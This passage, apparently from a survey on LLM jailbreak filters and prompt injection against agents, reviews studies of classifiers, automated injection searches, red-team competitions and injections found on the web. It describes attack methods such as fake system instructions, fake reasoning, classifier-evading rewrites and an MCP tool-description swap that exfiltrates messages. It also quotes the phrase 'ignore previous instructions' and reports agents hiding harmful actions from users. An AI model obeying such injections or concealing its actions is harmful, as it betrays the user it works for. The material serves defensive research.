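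The team compared the two using optimized text from GCG and AutoDAN, neither of which was in the dataset. The table counts only prompts that produced a harmful reply.

| Attack | Caught by the self-trained filter | Caught by the second monitor |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 14% | 79% |
| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |

The self-trained filter had overfitted to human jailbreaks. The AutoDAN result is more surprising than the GCG result because AutoDAN's text is usually readable. It suggests that an attack doesn't necessarily resemble a filter's training data just because it is readable.

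The second monitor caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks in the main dataset, but its false-alarm rate was 1%, ten times that of the self-trained filter. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible new threats for human analysts. The monitor detects only exploits that work with many payloads. A false claim to own a particular website, like those in the Talos logs, would probably not help with ten unrelated questions, so the monitor would miss it.

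The figures make the success of self-training look more certain than it is. The roughly 3,000 jailbreaks from JailbreakChat used only 76 different exploits, so the filter was given many of the same exploits repeatedly with new payloads. Nearly all the jailbreaks also came from different sources than the harmless prompts, the situation Fomin warns about. The study assumes that attackers don't know about the filter or try to get around it. All the data are from 2023, when slowly changing templates still worked.

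### Filters trained on generated attacks

Developers have nevertheless built strong filters largely from generated data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built filters for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team started with written rules about which subjects to allow and which to block. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers of both kinds, which the team varied using translation, paraphrase and known jailbreaking techniques. Another program used descriptions of known techniques to write new attacks, including long conversations. The training data also included harmless prompts from contractors.

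One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the model's reply as it is written and stops it if it becomes harmful. The second classifier makes it less important for the training data to match the form of real jailbreaks. If a role-play and a gibberish suffix both get the model to write the same harmful instructions, this classifier can detect the instructions in either case. It still needs examples of the right harms, which the written rules are meant to supply.

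Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, here meaning a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Some extracted harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. This version also refused far too many harmless requests.

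A later version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts it hadn't been trained on, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. But the human testers attacked the stricter early version, so their failure doesn't show that the later one was as strong.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers in further tests got past the prompt classifier by scattering a request through harmless material, and past the reply classifier by having the model answer in substitute words that made sense only alongside the question. These methods often made the answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under another.

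The team's remedy was a classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries to the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to the old one. That is about half the rate, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally easy to break, there would be roughly a one in four chance of finding 2 or fewer of the 15 weaknesses in the new one.

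Checking all traffic twice takes a lot of computing, so later versions screen it with a lightweight classifier and use a better one only on what the first flags. In an intermediate version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little computing time instead of causing a refusal, which makes rare attacks easier to handle. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Even if all of those flags were mistakes, and one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, there would be about five false alarms per attack, compared with 38 at the earlier rate of 0.38%.

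After more than 1,700 hours of testing, no one had found a method that got the final system to answer all eight test questions in full detail. The paid testers hadn't found one for the intermediate version either, but outside experts later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Paid testers can therefore spend many hours on a system and still miss weaknesses that experts with automated tools can find.

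Google has tested its filters on a wider range of unfamiliar inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes, small classifiers that read Gemini's activations, built to detect requests for help with hacking. The team trained them on ordinary traffic, expert-written attacks, harmless security questions and synthetic conversations, then tested them on these and other kinds of prompts. The table shows the errors of the probe the team chose for further experiments.

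| Test prompts | Kind of prompt included in training? | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Yes, from a different Google product | 0.7% flagged |
| Very long coding requests | No | 1.2% flagged |
| Harmless security questions | Yes | 6.7% flagged |
| Short attacks collected by experts | Yes | 8.6% missed |
| Attacks over several turns | Yes | 26.3% missed |
| Attacks in very long prompts | No | 3.0% missed |
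| Attacks using published jailbreaks | No | 2.4% missed |
| Attacks that Gemini rewrote as stories | No | 42.5% missed |

The probe missed fewer attacks with a published jailbreak than without one, perhaps because the jailbreak made them look more suspicious. It did worst when a language model had rewritten the request. R2D2, a retrained model rather than a filter, had the same weakness. Finding these failures didn't take much searching, since asking Gemini for a single rewrite worked about as well as the PAIR-based method the team tried first.

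Results on long prompts depended heavily on the probe's design. An older design trained on the same short examples missed 88% of attacks in very long prompts. Training it on long examples fixed this but cost 22 times as much. The chosen design did nearly as well with only short examples, so changing a filter's design, and not just its training data, can help it work on unfamiliar input.

When setting the threshold, the team weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are so rare. Even so, if one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a 0.7% false-alarm rate would mean about 77 false alarms for each attack caught. The team got its best results by letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini. They don't much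 reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them, so the team recommends combining them with measures aimed at users' accounts.

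## Prompt injection against agents: searched attacks and observed ones

Restricting suspicious accounts does little against prompt injection, because the harmful actions come from the victim's account. An agent that follows instructions planted in an email, a web page or a code file acts with the victim's access to mail, files and money.

### Why an attacker might pay for a search

A person trying to jailbreak a chatbot sees each reply and can reword the request. Someone who plants an injection has to write it before the agent reads it and may get only one chance with each victim, so they have more reason to perfect the text in advance. They can test it on their own copy of the product with a test inbox, where no victim will notice the failures. A text that works can then reach many people, and the attacker gains directly if the victims' agents hand over money or passwords.

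As in the distillation campaigns, reuse spreads the cost of a search. If $N$ agents read an injection and each success is worth $b$, a search that costs $c$ and raises the success rate from $s_0$ to $s_1$ pays when

$$N\,(s_1 - s_0)\,b > c.$$

If a search costs $10 and raises an attack's success rate from 1% to 50%, and each success is worth $1, the search pays for itself once 21 agents have read the text.

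*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the searches that Google DeepMind runs against its own models. A highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to create, so $10 is a realistic price for an attack on an undefended model.

### Google's searches and the retrained Gemini

In one of the tests, a user has mentioned a passport number earlier in the conversation and now asks Gemini to summarize the latest email. The email contains an injection meant to make Gemini send the number to the attacker. The attacker knows neither the number nor the rest of the conversation, so the team scores a candidate text $x$ by how often it works across $N$ invented conversations:

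$$\hat s(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A\big(M(u_i, d_i, x);\, d_i\big).$$

Here $u_i$ is what the user has written, $d_i$ is the private data, and $M$ is the model. $A$ is 1 if the model calls the function that sends $d_i$ to the attacker and 0 if it doesn't. PAIR and the original TAP look for a prompt that works on one request, whereas this search rewards text that works on users the attacker doesn't know. It also judges success more reliably, because a program can check which function the model called.

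The team ran three main searches. The first adapted TAP. In the second, called actor-critic, one model wrote injections and another suggested improvements, guided by how likely the target was to make the harmful call. The third, beam search, added random tokens to a plain instruction and kept those that made the call more likely. In every scenario, at least one of the three searches found an injection that worked against Gemini 2.0 without defenses in over 70% of unseen conversations.

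Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful injections, paired with responses that ignored them and did what the user had asked. The team tested the new model with injections optimized against the old one, and the injections' success rate fell from 92% to 18%. It then reran the searches against Gemini 2.5. The table shows how often the best injection from each search obtained a passport number.

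| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Averaged over the six combinations, the success rate fell from 89% to 42%, a relative drop of 53%. The relative drop on the old injections was 80%, so a developer who had tested only those would have overestimated the patch's effect. The two tests used different tools and data, so the comparison is inexact. Shi and colleagues also conclude that without the renewed search they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

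The training nearly eliminated attacks that rely on random tokens, but readable ones still worked, much as PAIR and TAP still worked after R2D2's training against gibberish. TAP did best in the calendar scenario, whose tool Google had left out of the training data. It needed only 2,160 queries to find its best injection there, half as many as against Gemini 2.0, so the training hadn't made the search longer.

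In that scenario, adding a warning after the retrieved text not to reveal private information lowered TAP's success rate more than the training did. With the warning, TAP's success rate was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But the scenarios require only one harmful function call, and Shi and colleagues think the warning probably overfits to them. It would also hinder a user who wants Gemini to share a passport number with an airline.

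### OpenAI's trained attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a search for prompt injections that work against the agent in Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker, which writes the injections. The attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which returns the actions and private reasoning it predicts the agent would produce. The attacker can then revise and retest the draft several times before settling on a final version.

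The attacker learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox with instructions to write a resignation letter. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email and resigns on the user's behalf.

OpenAI responded by moving all Atlas users to a newly trained model and strengthening the safeguards around it. The company gives no attack success rates from before or after the patch, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped or whether it withstood a renewed search.

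Some of the strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI presents this as an advantage, because it can fix a weakness before anyone uses it. Google's repair of Gmail's file identifier was similar, in that there may have been no real attacks. The automated attacker can also read reasoning that OpenAI hides from outsiders. This should help it find weaknesses sooner, but outsiders may struggle to find some of them.

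Finding more attacks by automated search doesn't guarantee a better defense. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times. Tava's trained jailbreak attackers similarly narrowed to fewer strategies, so a developer should count distinct strategies before counting attacks. Neither OpenAI nor Google expects to eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI compares it to scams, which are unlikely ever to disappear, and *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) says it isn't a problem to solve once and move on from.

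### What won in public competitions

People have searched for injections on a large scale too. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held a competition with about $170,000 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every scenario.

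Participants could attack an agent directly, as its user, or indirectly, through material it read. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. The gap was widest for attacks meant to make the agent take a forbidden action, at 4.2% against 36.8%. An agent's safety training may protect it better from its user than from material it reads, although the two kinds of attack didn't always involve the same tasks.

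A follow-up competition covered only indirect injection and added a requirement that the agent's final reply not reveal what it had done. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models from 2025. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents using tools such as email or shopping functions failed most often (4.8%), followed by agents operating a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

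Reported incidents probably undercount successful prompt injections, because victims can't report attacks they don't notice. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those its reply gave the user no sign of it.

The winning attacks were readable and often imitated something the model trusts. In the first competition, common strategies were fake system instructions, text that posed as the model's own reasoning, and claims that a new session had begun with different rules. Fake reasoning also ranked first in the second competition, at 4.3%, but the next two strategies were at 4.1% and 4.0%. Dziemian and colleagues turned off extended reasoning in most of the models, so the result may not hold for models that reason before acting.

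To measure transfer, the team reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus. An attacker who can find an injection for a well-defended agent can therefore probably use it against many others. Participants sometimes adapted a successful attack from one model to another, so the results may overstate how easily attacks transfer.

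One participant's template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with minor changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Searching for an attack is worth the effort when it can be reused this widely.

Participants in the competition saw the whole conversation leading up to the injection and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, information a real attacker would have to guess or find out. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. Newer models may also do better. Of the collected attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

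### Injections found on real web pages

The injections that people plant on public web pages are much cruder. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of an October 2025 crawl of the public web, and some pages from two services that scan internet servers. It confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About eight pages per million in the crawl contained one.

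Most of the text was copied. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and the most common one told the reader to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Two-thirds of the affected pages that had an archived copy already contained an injection a year earlier, which suggests that few authors revise their text when it fails.

Few of these injections had the aims that Google and OpenAI use in their searches. 8,469 were meant to make an agent produce garbage, 4,093 to stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 to expose automated visitors. About 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a job candidate, and only 13 were meant to obtain secrets. An injection could have several aims. Site operators wrote about 80% of the injections themselves, often to keep scrapers away, and a developer might not count it as a failure if an agent respected such a request.

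The team then gave 13 models 100 of these pages to summarize, each in four formats. The table shows the results alongside those of the searches and the second competition.

| Injections | Target | Success rate | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best results of Google's searches | Gemini 2.0, no defenses | Over 70% in every scenario | Private data sent to the attacker |
| Best results of renewed searches | Gemini 2.5 | 0% to 95% | Private data sent to the attacker |
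| All competition attempts | 13 models | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model | Harmful action, usually also concealed |
| Sample from real web pages | 13 models | 0.2% to 3.9%, depending on the format | Model followed the page instead of summarizing it |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because a search's rate is for the best text it found, while the competition's rate counts every failed draft. A low rate in the web tests can also reflect errors as well as resistance to the attack. Pages with all their code intact had the lowest rate, but a quarter of those trials ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model. Plain text, which doesn't show that an instruction was invisible to human readers, had the highest rate.

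Commercial models followed the instructions in the pages in only 0.6% of trials. In this respect, agents may resemble mature compilers more than chatbots do. In the compilers that Marcozzi and colleagues studied, developers had already fixed the bugs that common code would trigger. If agents are similar, training on more copies of "ignore previous instructions" would achieve little, and the remaining risk would come from texts that someone has worked to refine.

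The web data can't show how rare such texts are. Khodayari and colleagues looked for pages by matching a list of 3,963 known phrases and their variants, most of them orders to disregard instructions or change roles. As expected from that list, nearly all the injections they found were of that kind. An injection produced by automated search that presented a theft as a routine compliance step might contain none of the phrases. The crawl also leaves out private email, where an attacker after one company's data would have more reason to send such an injection.

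Google ran a similar scan with similar limits. It found mostly pranks, search-engine manipulation and attempts to deter scrapers, along with a few injections aimed at stealing data or deleting files. The injections aimed at stealing data didn't use the more advanced prompts that researchers published in 2025. Injections that Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though from a low level.

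Google's explanation is that injection used to seem difficult and each success was worth little, because a hijacked agent often couldn't carry out a harmful task reliably. In the formula above, a small $b$ can make even a cheap search unprofitable. Google expects more attacks, and more sophisticated ones, as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

### Signs of more serious attackers

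Some criminals already put in more effort. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that the company reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 injections aimed at software that reviews advertisements. They used invisible text, several encodings, several languages and code that assembled the instructions only after the page had loaded. Their message was simply that a compliance team had already approved the ad.

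The false claim of approval resembles the false claims of permission in the Talos logs. Most of the sophistication went into hiding the text from people and scanners, whereas Google's and OpenAI's searches focus mainly on making the model obey. Putting many versions on one page is a crude substitute for a private search. If each version had an independent 2% chance of working, 24 of them would have a 38% chance of at least one success, although versions of one message probably tend to fail together. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past a deployed ad checker.

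The same article describes injections meant to make agents buy a subscription, delete a database or crash the machine they ran on. Unit 42 chose its examples from the traffic it monitors, so they are evidence of what some attackers want, but not of how many such attackers there are.

Other figures suggest much more activity. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites Check Point, another security company, which detected injection in nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed in May 2026, about five times the rate in March. That is far more than eight per million, but it is a share of prompts rather than pages. Agents may visit affected pages often, and attackers may prefer email and documents to public pages. When attacks are this rare, false alarms could also make up a large part of the detections.

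Check Point also reports that attackers plant malicious configuration files, which an agent loads and trusts in every new session. This matters especially for coding agents, which routinely read files that other people wrote. Participants in the second competition also attacked coding agents through configuration files, code comments and descriptions of proposed changes. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing injection tools by August 2026. Like the jailbreak services, such tools could spread the cost of a search over many buyers.

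### Flaws in permissions and product design

An injection does harm only if the product lets the agent act on it. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. As SmarterArticles describes it, the user installs a harmless-looking tool that supplies a random fact each day. Later, the tool's owner changes its description to include instructions about a different tool, which sends WhatsApp messages and which the user has already approved. The agent then uses that tool to send the user's message history to the attacker.

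The model followed a malicious instruction here, and training might make it less likely to do so. But the product also let a tool's description change after installation and let one tool's text control how the model used another. A search that rewrites emails while keeping the tools fixed would never find this weakness, and training the model on those emails would not fix it. If the product asked for approval again whenever a description changed, the user would have a chance to stop the attack, whatever its wording.

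Fortune (2025) describes another case, a demonstration against Atlas in which a button on a web page secretly copies a malicious link to the clipboard. The agent clicks the button while doing what the user asked, and the user later pastes the link without knowing where it came from. Training the model to ignore planted instructions doesn't help, because the attack doesn't depend on the agent following any.

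*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams of outside researchers broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets ranged from Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, to an agent's stored memory. A search that starts each trial with an empty memory can't find an injection that does its damage in a later session.

A search can still reveal faults outside the model if the developer examines how the attacks worked. OpenAI says its attacker's successes also revealed gaps in monitoring and other safeguards. In the resignation example, the developer could train the agent to distrust the email or make it ask before sending anything to the user's employer. The second measure works however the email is worded, as long as the user reads the request.

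The level of protection needed depends on the attacker. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, argues that a filter that stops 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1% and may need only one success. This is true of someone searching for a way into a particular company. But a filter that stopped 99% of the copied templates on public web pages would prevent nearly all of whatever harm they do, because their authors rarely revise them.

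Limits on what an agent can do protect against both kinds of attacker, because they reduce the harm per success, $h_f$, without anyone having to predict the attack text. Shi and colleagues recommend combining training with designs such as CaMeL, which treats the model as an untrusted part of the system. Atlas has a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's accounts. This prevents it from leaking the user's email, but also from answering it.
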